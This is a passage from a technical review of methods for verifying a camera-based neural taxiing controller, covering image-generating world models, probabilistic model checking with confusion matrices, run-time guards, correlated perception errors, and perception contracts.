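In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) aim to build a better substitute for the camera using a world model, a network that learns to predict what a system will observe. Their model also generates an image from a state and some latent variables, but each latent variable is meant to be a physical quantity with a known range, such as the height of the sun.

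This would let a proof show that the aircraft is safe under conditions that people can check, such as the sun being between 20 and 60 degrees above the horizon, provided that the model draws those conditions correctly. A proof that the aircraft is safe for latent values between −0.8 and 0.8 would not help an airport decide when to allow taxiing.

The model first turns the state into a coarse picture, which several layers enlarge and refine. The latent variables act only near the end, where they rescale and shift the values of whole layers of the picture. In symbols, a layer *h* becomes

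$$(1+\gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z)$$

where *γ* and *β* are simple linear functions of the latent variables. The state thus determines where things are, and the latent variables mostly determine how they look. There is no discriminator. Training compares each generated picture directly with the recorded one, using the difference between pixels and a second measure called structural similarity, which compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

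Akinwande and colleagues tested the taxiing models on 1,002 of the 10,000 released images, which they had kept out of their own training data:

| Model | Parameters | Root-mean-square pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger generator, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Distilled generator | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
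| Medium world model | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

At the same size as the distilled generator, the world model cuts the pixel error by about a fifth. The distilled generator even had an advantage, since the larger network it copied had trained on all 10,000 images, including the test images. (The larger generator in the table is a different one. Its original weights were never released, so the team retrained it.)

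The comparison favours the world models in other ways. They were trained to optimise nearly the same measures that the test used, whereas the larger generator was trained to fool a discriminator and the distilled one to copy a generator trained that way. The test also took only one picture per state from each model, with the latent variables of the taxiing models in the middle of their range. A generator that draws sharp dashes in the wrong place can score worse than one that draws a faint average of all the possible positions, even though other latent values might give the right picture. The scores therefore measure the quality of the central picture, but a proof depends on whether the full range of pictures includes the real one. The recall metric measures this, but the paper gives no recall distances.

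The taxiing scores also provide little evidence about physical latent variables. The paper names such a variable only for a car-braking task with colour images, where it is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees. It names none for taxiing, where the image labels give only the aircraft's position and heading. Distance along the runway would be an obvious choice because it determines where the dashes appear, but the latent variables in this design are better suited to changing the light than to moving objects around the picture. It is an open question whether the model could draw a wing's shadow moving across the runway.

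The pixel errors in the table are large compared with the disturbances in the stress tests. The best model's average error is 0.032, and the largest pixel difference in any image is at least as big as the root-mean-square difference. A proof that allowed every pixel to change by that much would have to cover disturbances like those that drove the aircraft off the taxiway at 0.028, so it could not succeed, at least with the original controller. The closest image a model can generate may be much nearer to the real one than its central image is, but the argument in the last section would still need a far smaller gap or a narrower description of how real and generated images differ.

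Akinwande and colleagues did not rerun the taxiing proof with their model, because earlier teams had already verified that system. It is therefore unknown whether the aircraft still stays on the runway with the better generated images. The exact method of Cai and colleagues would not work on the new model, which contains operations other than ReLUs.

The braking results suggest that a new taxiing proof is feasible. On the grayscale version, with the older image generator, the team's verification procedure settled all 10,000 cells, including the 38 percent that Cai and colleagues had left inconclusive at 20 commands a second. On the colour version, the older generator made the problem too large for the memory of a data-centre graphics chip. A world model with fewer than 29,000 parameters made it manageable, and the procedure settled over 80 percent of the cells, proving 4,677 safe and finding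 failures in 3,498. These results still concern images from a driving simulator, and in the paper's words, "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

### One picture for each state

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, instead remove the latent variables. They argue that variables without a physical meaning force a verifier to consider many pictures that no camera would take. Their deterministic world model draws exactly one picture for each state. On four simulated control tasks, none of them taxiing, its pictures were closer to the real ones than those of an adversarially trained generator, and the calculated range for the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

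The training adds a term that penalizes any difference between the controller's action on the generated picture and its action on the real one. This measures how well the generated picture replaces the real one more directly than pixel similarity does. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, adding the term raised the mean squared pixel error slightly, from 0.0023 to 0.0029, but cut the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018. The difference between the car's simulated and real paths fell from about 3 percent of the state range to 0.07 percent. However, the camera model is tailored to one controller, so a team that retrains its controller may have to retrain the camera model too.

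For taxiing, having only one picture per state is a serious restriction, because the aircraft can have the same cross-track and heading error at a centerline dash or at a gap, and one picture can't show both. Adding distance along the runway to the state would fix this but multiply the number of grid cells. Geng and colleagues warn that their model may work poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting. Their guarantees, too, apply only to the system with generated pictures.

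### Drawing the runway by geometry

The remaining alternative is to calculate the picture from the laws of perspective, without a learned image generator. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft that lands by camera, treating the runway as two straight lines, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. A point's horizontal position in the picture is proportional to its sideways distance from the camera divided by its distance ahead.

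ReLU networks can't perform this division exactly, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the lines fall in the image, which does the division in advance. They can then write the rest of the camera as a ReLU network with weights set by hand and join it to the controller, as Katz and colleagues joined their generator to the small network. The camera network uses no training data, so mode collapse can't occur and no latent range needs trimming.

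In this model, every pixel is either black or white and the picture contains only the two lines, so it leaves out grey asphalt, shadows and worn paint. The small network learned from greyscale pictures, so using the method for TaxiNet would require either a different network or an extra step, with its own proof, that extracts the lines from the camera image.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, build a similar camera model for any flat marking of known shape. They use it to train a network that estimates the camera's position and angle with a certified limit on the error. The guarantee still holds if the real image differs from the ideal one by up to a set amount of pixel noise. The taxiing proofs lack this kind of bound. In tests on real images of a traffic sign from an event-based camera, which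 records changes in brightness, the errors stayed within the certified limit.

The method requires a calibrated camera, a picture converted to black and white, and a marking that is entirely in view. A centerline that runs beyond the edge of the picture does not meet the last condition. Evenly spaced dashes are also a problem, because they look the same from many points along the runway, and the guarantee excludes positions far apart that produce the same picture. The method therefore suits a single painted marking beside a taxiway better than the line that TaxiNet follows.

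Linking generated images to the camera statistically would require less than proving a bound for every image. Geng and colleagues suggest bounding how far the real and simulated paths are likely to differ, but leave this to later work. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2026) combines image generators and reachable sets with statistical bounds that assume no particular distribution, and gives a partly probabilistic guarantee.

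## Estimating the probability of leaving the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues, from NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of York and Boeing, avoided the gap between generated and real images by leaving images out of their model. They ran the Boeing network on 11,108 labelled pictures, counted its mistakes of each kind, and used the counts to represent both the camera and the network in the model. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, whereas the earlier methods tried to prove that it never does.

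The method works for a network of any size because it needs only the network's outputs. But every probability depends on how well the 11,108 pictures represent what the camera will record.

### From counts to a Markov chain

The controller in this study accepts only a few distinct inputs, so the team sorted the true states and the estimates into classes. There are five for position: centred (within 1.6 m of the centerline), near left and near right (1.6 to 4.8 m), and far left and far right (4.8 to 8 m). Heading has three: straight (within about 11.7 degrees of the centerline's direction), and left and right (from there to 35 degrees). A table called a confusion matrix then shows how many images from each true class the network assigned to each estimated class. For heading, it comes to this:

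| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

Each percentage is a count divided by the total for its row. If *C*(*s*, *y*) is the number of images with true class *s* and estimated class *y*, the model uses

$$\alpha(s, y) = \frac{C(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} C(s,y')}$$

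as the probability that the network outputs *y* when the truth is *s*. For an aircraft heading straight, the probability of a correct answer is 4,748/7,035, or 0.675.

The position estimates are biased toward the centre. The network correctly classified 84 percent of the images from centred aircraft but only 25 percent of those from the far left. It classified 38 percent of the far-left images as centred. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the training images mostly showed an aircraft following the line. They note that the network almost never confuses the left side of the taxiway with the right. It does confuse headings, however, and classified 211 images of an aircraft pointing right as pointing left.

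The rest of the model has no randomness. Given the two estimated classes, the controller turns left, turns right or holds the current heading. Turning away from straight shifts both heading and position by one class, turning back to straight shifts only the heading, and holding an angled heading moves the aircraft one class sideways. Together with the probabilities above, these rules form a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and chance. The chain has 15 ordinary states, one for each combination of position and heading. It also has error states for an aircraft that is more than 8 m from the centerline, and so off the taxiway, or that has a heading error of more than 35 degrees, which would make it hard to manoeuvre.

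PRISM, a program for probabilistic model checking, calculates the probability of reaching an error state. It does not simulate random runs. It starts with a probability of 1 on the initial state and works out how that probability spreads over the states with each command:

$$p_{k+1}(s') = \sum_{s} p_k(s)\,P(s,s')$$

where *P*(*s*, *s*′) is the chance of moving from *s* to *s*′. Probability that enters an error state stays there, so the total after *k* commands is the chance of having failed by then. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) lists earlier uses of the technique on airbags, pacemakers and satellites. With only 15 ordinary states the calculation is fast, and a run of 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

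### Two wrong turns in a row

The published code contains all the probabilities, so a reader can trace a failure by hand. If the aircraft starts centered and straight, it should hold its heading, which it does with probability 0.614. It makes a needless right turn mainly when the network classifies the position correctly but the heading as left, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304, or 0.256. Misclassifying the position as left of center adds 0.010, for a total of 0.266.

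The aircraft is now near right and pointing right. The controller issues the correct command, a left turn, with probability 0.764. But the network may classify the aircraft as centred (0.339) and pointing left (0.107), and the controller then turns it further right, past the 35-degree limit. This combination and a rarer one that produces the same command have a total probability of 0.037. The first wrong turn had a probability of 0.266, so the chance of both is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1 percent.

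The same failure on the left is far less likely. A needless left turn has a probability of 0.121, but a second one follows it only about four times in 100,000, because the network recognises a left heading well. Păsăreanu and colleagues think the camera's position may explain the difference.

Leaving the taxiway takes at least three commands. The most likely sequence is a needless right turn followed by two commands that hold the heading when the aircraft should turn back. Its probability is 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9 percent.

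These failure rates are high for a few seconds of taxiing, although the code does not define how long a step lasts. They cannot be compared with the proofs about the small network, because those proofs assumed a different controller and a 10 m limit.

### A guard made from rules about neurons

The team also tested a guard, a run-time monitor that rejects an image when the network seems likely to get it wrong. The guard's rules come from Prophecy, a tool that Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues had already applied to the Boeing network in *Case Study* (2021). Prophecy records the network's neuron activity on many labelled images, then trains a decision tree to find combinations of activity that go with correct or incorrect estimates.

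An estimate counts as incorrect here if it is off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. One of the guard's rules has eight conditions on neurons in two of the network's last layers, such as that a particular neuron's output is below −0.998. Of 5,554 images used to find the rules, 755 met all eight conditions, and the network's estimates were incorrect for all 755. Checking such a rule takes little extra time, because the network computes the neuron values anyway.

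When the guard rejects an image, the system reads the camera again. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts or switches to a fail-safe state. The table shows the guard's effect. Its last two rows follow from the probabilities in the published code.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
| Position in the correct class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading in the correct class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
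| Mean errors | 1.185 m, 7.86 degrees | 1.07 m, 6.39 degrees |
| Past 35 degrees within two commands | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Off the taxiway within three commands | 0.91% | 0.40% |

The guard more than halves both failure probabilities, though it improves accuracy by only a few percentage points, because a failure requires several mistakes in a row and the reductions in the chance of each mistake multiply. The chance of a needless first turn to the right falls only from 0.266 to 0.237, but the chance of the second wrong turn falls from 0.037 to 0.018. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the guard also lowers the failure probabilities over longer runs.

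The guard is still unreliable on single images. The network gets the heading class wrong for nearly a quarter of the images the guard accepts. The counts also imply that the network got the class right for about 42 percent of the 1,983 images the guard rejects, though some of those estimates may have been more than 5 degrees off.

Nobody has proved that the rules hold for new images. The verifier Marabou could not handle the Boeing network's convolutional layers and smooth activation functions, so Kadron and colleagues tested their rules on 2,777 other images. The best rules for detecting incorrect estimates were right more than 70 percent of the time. Kadron's 13,885 images for finding rules and 2,777 for testing them total 16,662, as do the 5,554 and 11,108 images in the guard study, so the two studies probably split the same collection in different ways. If they split it at random, nearly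 identical pictures from the same trip down the runway could be on both sides of the split, which would have made Kadron's test easier.

Kadron and colleagues were able to prove a weaker property for the small network. For 33 of 111 image sequences, they showed that the estimated cross-track error stays within 10 m for every image that lies in a box around the sequence and activates the same neurons. This limits the size of the estimate but does not guarantee that it is correct.

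### How certain the probabilities are

The probabilities in the chain are estimates from a limited number of images. The crucial 10.7 percent, for example, is 211 out of 1,972 images. If those images were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 9.3 to 12.1 percent.

The team used a program called FACT to calculate how such uncertainty affects the final result. FACT treats the probabilities in the chain as unknowns (17 of them in the version without the guard) and derives a formula for the chance of failure. It then searches for the formula's lowest and highest values with each unknown kept within its confidence interval. The guard made the resulting intervals lower and narrower.

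FACT could not go beyond a setting of four steps within two hours because the formula grows too quickly. For the heading violation above, the main term is a product of four unknowns (0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107). Each further command adds two factors to every term and creates new terms for the new routes to failure. Finding the extremes of such a formula is a hard optimization problem. The step counter in the code starts at one, so a setting of four steps allows only three commands, the fewest in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway.

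The network never classified any of the 629 far-right images as left of center, so the chain gives that mistake a probability of zero, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.5 percent. The team left such transitions out of the confidence analysis because including them slowed it down too much. In the one case where they could compare, with a setting of three steps, including them took 141 seconds instead of 6 and barely changed the interval.

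A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the images are unrepresentative, collecting more of the same kind will narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Bright images and dark images

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples of what the camera will record and that conditions do not change over time. Watson, Alur and colleagues, including three of the original authors, tested the effect of dropping the second assumption in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, which uses separate confusion matrices for bright and dark images.

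The network classified the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones. The original figure of 70 percent averages these two rates, which implies that roughly 43 percent of the images were bright. For a centred aircraft heading straight, the network got both position and heading right in 964 bright images and mistook the heading for left in 44. In the dark images, it got both right in 499 and made that mistake in 621. The needless right turn in the worked example would therefore happen mostly in poor light.

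The next table shows the probability of breaking either limit within 40 steps (two blocks of 20). The pooled row uses the mixed images, as the original study did.

| Light in the two blocks | Starts centred and straight | Starts on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.399 |

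The starting conditions have to hold with only 90 percent probability, and the calculation assumes the worst states for the remaining 10 percent. This allowance accounts for most of the 0.030. A comparison with the far-right column shows that an aircraft that is certain to start centred and straight in good light fails in at most about 1 percent of runs.

In the pooled model, the light in effect varies at random from one image to the next, so a dark image can fall between two bright ones. This hardly changes the average. Weighting the all-bright and all-dark results by their shares of the images gives about 0.33, close to the pooled 0.307. But no actual trip has average light, so an operator who relied on the pooled number would greatly overestimate the probability of leaving the taxiway at noon and greatly underestimate it at dusk.

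Watson and colleagues also bounded the risk when nobody knows how the light will change. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely states that still holds after any block of 20 steps, bright or dark, provided that the aircraft has not failed. If the chance of failure in one such block is at most *ε*, the chance over *k* blocks is at most

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k$$

For bright light alone, they proved this with *ε* = 0.01, which gives a bound of 4.9 percent for 100 steps. For any mixture of bright and dark, *ε* was 0.306 and the 100-step bound was 84 percent, which is too high to be useful. Watson and colleagues warn that their error probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt" because the models are very abstract.

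### What the coarse classes hide

The classes are so wide that a failure may not appear in the Markov chain at all. An aircraft 1.5 m right of the centerline and pointing 11 degrees to the right counts as centred and straight. If it holds that heading at 5 m/s, it will be more than 8 m from the line in about seven seconds, but in the chain it stays centred for as long as the controller holds the heading. The classes can also make the aircraft seem less safe than it is. An aircraft pointing 12 degrees right counts as one turn away from breaking the 35-degree limit, just like one pointing 34 degrees right. The chain is therefore not an over-approximation, and its probabilities could be too low or too high.

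Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, set out to make such models err only on the safe side. They criticize the TaxiNet study for ignoring how perception varies within a class, and they make three changes:

- A confidence interval replaces each single probability. It is strict enough that all the intervals are likely to be correct at once.
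- Each interval becomes wider by the amount that the network's success rate seems to change from one end of the class to the other. The team estimates this change by fitting a smooth curve to the data.
- The model of the motion includes every class that the vehicle could reach from anywhere in its current class.

PRISM can then find the worst case without deriving a formula as FACT does. This avoids the limit of three commands but makes the result less precise. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability of safety lies within the calculated range, at a chosen confidence level, if the fitted curve does not understate the variation within a class.

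They tested this on a simulated car that has to brake for a stationary vehicle. They measured the detector's success rate on 181,000 images, then ran the whole system 500 times, which produced 330 crashes. The range from their method agreed with the measured crash rate for every class width they tried. With confidence intervals but no widening, the range agreed only when the classes were narrow. With single probabilities, as in the PRISM analysis of TaxiNet, the result did not agree with the measured rate at any class width.

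But narrower classes need more data. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) used a similar interval model for the MountainCar task, with 1,008 classes and 100 images for each. Split among that many classes, Boeing's 11,108 images would average only 11 per class. Class width can also greatly change the result. When the team halved it in a simpler navigation task, the guaranteed chance of success rose from 3.6 percent to 99.98 percent.

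Peper and colleagues also addressed the assumption that conditions never change. They collect new data where the system will operate and calculate how likely it is that the error rates there still fall within the model's intervals. In the navigation task, this confidence was between 65 and 78 percent when conditions had not changed, and zero in all ten cases where conditions had changed enough to make the old guarantee wrong. These figures are medians over all the classes, so up to half of the classes could fit worse. They chose the median because classes with few data points made the minimum unstable, but their theorem about safety in a new environment applies to the minimum, which is more conservative. Neither they nor Cleaveland's team tested their methods on TaxiNet.

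### Errors that last

In all of these models, the network's error on each image is independent of its errors on other images, given the aircraft's state and the general conditions. Real causes of error, such as the afternoon shadow and the runway crossing that Fremont and colleagues found, last longer than one image.

The network makes long runs of errors on the Boeing images themselves. Kadron and colleagues looked for successive images that matched the same Prophecy rule. For one rule about incorrect heading estimates, the longest run was 65 images. If half of all images had such an error and the errors were independent, the chance of 65 in a row would be about 3 in 10^20. In one run of incorrect position estimates, a blue line on the ground was among the parts of the picture that affected the rule's neurons. The line probably caused errors for as long as it was in view.

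Such runs also make the confidence intervals too narrow. Sixty-five nearly identical pictures provide little more information than one, so the uncertainty is greater than it would be with 11,108 independent pictures.

In the worked example, the two wrong turns have probabilities of 0.266 and 0.037, and multiplying them assumes that their causes are unrelated. If instead the same shadow causes both, so that the network makes the first mistake whenever it would make the second, the chance of both is 0.037, almost four times the original result. If the two mistakes never occur under the same conditions, the chance is zero. The confusion matrix is the same in all three cases, so adding more images cannot distinguish between them if the analysis only counts images one at a time.

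The probability of an abort depends even more on the assumption of independence. The guard rejects 17.9 percent of images, and the system aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, the chance of that would be 0.179 to the tenth power, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the low probability of an abort as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well. But if a shadow causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine. If causes always lasted that long, the system would abort on up to 17.9 percent of its attempts to get an estimate. Taking images less often would make them less alike, but the aircraft would travel farther while it waited for ten of them. At one image per second, the rate in the simulations of Julian and colleagues, it would travel about 50 m.

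Research on cars had already shown that the length of a run of errors can matter more than the average error rate. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle that its sensors sometimes failed to detect. Raising the detection rate above about 75 percent brought no improvement, but the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more. *The missing link* (2021) therefore requires a safety argument to include an explicit formula that connects errors on single images to the sequences that cause accidents. The formula can differ between conditions such as rain and clear weather.

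Assuming that misses in different images are independent can make a strict target seem easier to meet than it is. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) considers an aircraft that has to detect a certain type of sign while taxiing, with less than a 2 in 10,000 chance of missing it per taxi operation. The paper's calculation treats the images as independent trials. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 20 percent of images, and one detection in six images is enough. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is 0.2 to the sixth power, or about 0.6 in 10,000, which meets the target. If whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all six, the probability is 20 percent, a thousand times the target.

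Some recent work examines a related assumption, that different errors in the same image are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed this about position and heading to keep their model simple, and Watson and colleagues removed the assumption by counting the two together. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) measures the assumption's effect on an estimator that outputs a set of possible states instead of a single guess. When a shared disturbance affected several features at once, compensating for the wrong assumption made the sets up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. Oversized sets err on the side of safety, but this result does not address errors that persist over time.

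The proofs with generated images don't need to assume independence over time because they don't estimate probabilities. The same is true of the worst-case analysis of the Boeing network in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

To keep the probabilities, a model would have to include the lasting causes in its state, as Watson and colleagues did with light. PRISM could handle a chain with ten types of light and shadow, since it would have only 150 ordinary states. The data would be harder to get. Boeing's collection contains 398 images of an aircraft on the far left, about 40 for each of the ten conditions. If the network made a certain mistake in four of those 40, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of that mistake would run from about 3 to 24 percent, even if the 40 images were independent.

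## Stating what the network must get right

In the study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, the probability of leaving the taxiway depends on the pictures that Boeing supplied. An analysis can avoid this dependence by leaving out the camera and the network and calculating which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. The result is a requirement for any perception network that might steer the aircraft. It is much easier to compute than a proof about images because the controller and the aircraft's motion are simple.

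### Tolerance depends on the aircraft's state

The steering law used in most of the proofs multiplies cross-track error by 0.74 and heading error by 0.44. Suppose the aircraft is 1 m off the centerline and pointing parallel to it, and the network estimates its position correctly. If the network's heading estimate has the aircraft angled toward the line by more than 0.74/0.44, or about 1.7 degrees, the controller steers away from the line. At 8 m, the heading estimate must be off by about 13.5 degrees to reverse the steering. A single accuracy target, such as "heading within 5 degrees", would be too loose near the line and stricter than necessary further out.

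Requiring only that every command steer toward the line would also be a mistake. This is too strict near the line, since at 10 cm a heading error of 0.17 degrees reverses the steering without putting the aircraft in danger. It is also too weak further out. An aircraft could be 7.5 m from the line and pointing 5 degrees outward, with every heading estimate 13 degrees too far inward. Every command would then steer it toward the line, but so gently that after two seconds it would be 8.05 m out, past an 8 m limit. If the aircraft instead started on the line and pointed along it, it would stay within about 7.8 m under any sequence of heading errors of up to 13 degrees.

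Whether an error is tolerable therefore depends on the states that earlier errors could have led to. The usual solution is an invariant, a set *I* of safe states that includes every starting state and that the aircraft cannot leave in one step. If *M*(*x*) is the set of estimates allowed at state *x*, *g* the steering law and *D* the motion, the condition is

$$\forall x \in I,\ \forall y \in M(x):\quad D(x,\, g(y)) \in I$$

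A condition on a single step then guarantees safety for any length of time, as with the safe cells in the proof by Katz and colleagues.

### Computing the weakest assumption

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and Yu applied this idea to the taxiing system with the Boeing network. They computed a weakest assumption, which allows every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. It is the weakest because it forbids only sequences that can make the aircraft unsafe. If a network violates it, the system can fail.

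Their basic model has the same heading classes, steering commands and safety limits (8 m and 35 degrees) as the probability study, but only three classes for position, with borders 2.7 m either side of the centerline. The team first checked that the system is safe with perfect perception, so that only wrong estimates could cause a failure. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Model the controller and the motion as a graph whose arrows carry labels for true states, estimates and commands. The estimates can take any value, whatever the true state is.
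2. Add the safety property as an error state, with an arrow into it for every move that breaks a limit. Then hide all labels except the true states and the estimates.
3. Propagate errors backward. If a hidden move or an update of the true state leads from a point to the error state, that point also counts as an error. The network can only choose its estimates, so it could not prevent such a move.
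4. Make the graph deterministic. The same sequence of labels may lead to several points, and the algorithm merges these into one. The merged point is an error if any of its members is.
5. Allow every sequence that the system can never produce, then remove the error state and all arrows into it. The remaining graph is the assumption.

The result shows how tolerance changes with the state, even in such a coarse model:

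| True state | Safe commands | Safe estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centred, pointing straight | All | 9 |
| Right of centre, pointing straight | Hold heading, turn left | 6 |
| Right of centre, pointing right | Turn left | 3 |

In the last row, the network may report the aircraft as centred, an error of perhaps several metres, if it also reports that the aircraft points right. The team calls such rules local specifications. A network that satisfies them all also satisfies the assumption. They are easy to test because each concerns a single labelled image, and they allow some errors that an ordinary accuracy test would count as failures. Boeing was using them to help write requirements for the network.

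The Boeing network does not meet these requirements. The paper's appendix gives separate error rates for position and heading, measured on Boeing's 11,108 images and written as transition probabilities in PRISM model-checker code. According to these rates, when the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the network gives one of the three safe estimates only about 74 percent of the time.

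### The premise that nobody can prove

The assumption fits into a standard rule of assume-guarantee reasoning, a way to verify a system in parts:

$$\frac{\langle A,\, M_1,\, P\rangle \qquad \langle \mathit{true},\, M_2,\, A\rangle}{\langle \mathit{true},\, M_1 \parallel M_2,\, P\rangle}$$

*M*₁ is the controller and the aircraft's motion, and *M*₂ is the camera and the network. *P* is the safety property, and *A* is the assumption. The first premise is that *M*₁ is safe in any system that satisfies *A*. The second is that *M*₂ always satisfies *A*. If both premises hold, the whole system is safe, which is the conclusion below the line.

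The first premise is true by construction. The team considers the second infeasible to prove because the network is complex and there is no precise model of the camera, the same gap that led other researchers to use image generators. The rule does not remove these obstacles, but it defines exactly what the camera and the network have to do.

The team therefore enforces the second premise with a run-time monitor, which checks the sequence of estimates against the assumption and aborts if the network produces a forbidden one. The monitor may be unable to measure the true state, so the team computed a second version of the assumption that uses only estimates. Such a version is always at least as strict as the first, and for some systems it would forbid everything.

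For the basic TaxiNet model, this assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and the motion. With 101 position classes, the assumption has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and the motion, and it took 82 seconds to compute on a laptop. In all seven versions the team tried, the assumption has two fewer states than there are possible estimates.

The reason for this pattern is that the monitor works by dead reckoning. The model's motion contains no randomness, so the starting state and the commands determine the true state. The monitor can keep track of the aircraft without ever checking whether an estimate is correct, and it needs one state for each true state that the aircraft can occupy. (Two combinations never occur, because the aircraft cannot be in the outermost class on one side while pointing toward the other.)

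This makes the guarantee depend heavily on the motion model. A real aircraft is affected by wind and tyre slip, and three heading classes cannot describe exactly how far it turns. The monitor's assumed position would drift from the true one, and the monitor could then allow a command that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that another sensor might sometimes supply the true state, which would avoid this problem.

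The team used PRISM to confirm that the monitored aircraft never breaks either limit in the model. PRISM also calculated the probability that the network would violate the assumption and trigger an abort. For both networks tested, this probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate network.

The error rates in the appendix imply that, starting centred and straight, the system aborts with a probability of 7.7 percent within two commands, 27 percent within five and 49 percent within ten. In this model the monitor intervenes only when the next command would break a limit, so these are also the probabilities of failure without a monitor. They are much higher than in the model with five position classes, where the aircraft broke the heading limit within two commands about 1 percent of the time. With three classes, a single wrong turn takes the aircraft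 from the centre to the outermost class, so the next mistake can take it off the taxiway. The choice of classes therefore strongly affects how often the monitor seems to intervene. Like the earlier probabilities, these figures assume that errors in successive images are independent.

### Contracts fitted to one network

A group at the University of Illinois instead starts from a particular network and measures its errors. The group then looks for a bound on those errors, called a perception contract, that is strict enough to keep the system safe. Boeing partly funded the work, but the studies described below used road vehicles, farm robots, landing aircraft and drones, not TaxiNet.

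*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contract *M* that assigns a set of allowed estimates to each true state and has two requirements, conformance and correctness. Conformance means the network's estimate is always in that set, under every environmental condition the contract covers. Correctness means the system is safe whichever estimate in the set perception returns. Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder.

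Hsieh, Li and colleagues present an early version of the method in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They studied a simulated electric car that follows a 4 m wide lane at 2.8 m/s. The car detects the lane with LaneNet, a published network far larger than TaxiNet's. They divided the car's possible offsets and headings into 40 to 160 cells and built the contract for each cell in two steps.

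In the first step, the team ran the perception system on labelled images from the cell and fitted a linear formula that predicts the system's average estimate from the true values. The allowed set is a circle around this prediction, so a consistent bias moves the circle without necessarily enlarging it.

The second step uses the safety requirement and no images. For each circle, an optimization program searches for the estimate closest to the centre that would make the car violate the invariant. The radius is slightly less than the distance to that estimate, so the circle is as large as safety allows, whether or not it contains the network's actual estimates. With the coarsest grid, this calculation took about 7 seconds per cell. The team then replaced the perception system with the circles and verified the controller's code using CBMC, a tool that checks C programs.

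The safety of the system with the circles is proved, but conformance is only sampled. The team collected at least 300 test images per cell and counted how many estimates fell inside the circle. If that share is *p̂* in a sample of *N* independent images, then with confidence 1 − *δ* the true share *p* satisfies

$$p \;\ge\; \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\delta}{2N}}$$

With 300 images and 90 percent confidence, the true share of images in which the network meets the contract could be up to 6.2 percentage points lower than the measured share. The measured share was over 90 percent in several cells of the finest grid, but even in those cells the network may break the contract in more than one image out of ten. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the share as the probability that the system is safe, because nobody knows how closely the sampled conditions match real ones.

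Conformance was worst at the centre of the lane, which is the safest place. The invariant required that a combined measure of offset and heading error never increase. For a perfectly centred car the measure can only increase, so almost no error was acceptable there. When the team replaced this requirement with a fixed upper limit on the measure, the problem disappeared. Scores remained low for cars near the edge of the studied region and pointing outward, where the car is in real danger. The farm robot, which drives between rows of corn or tobacco, showed the same pattern.

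### Letting a program write the contract

Circles describe only crudely what a controller can tolerate. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, instead learned contracts as decision trees, which combine simple inequalities about the true and estimated values. They used the same kinds of vehicle.

Two programs, a learner and a teacher, take turns. The learner receives pairs of true and estimated values, labelled as acceptable or not, and builds a tree that classifies all of them correctly. The teacher then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, it adds the pair to the data as unacceptable, and the learner builds a new tree. The process ends when the teacher finds none. The finished contract accepts all the network's safe estimates on the training images.

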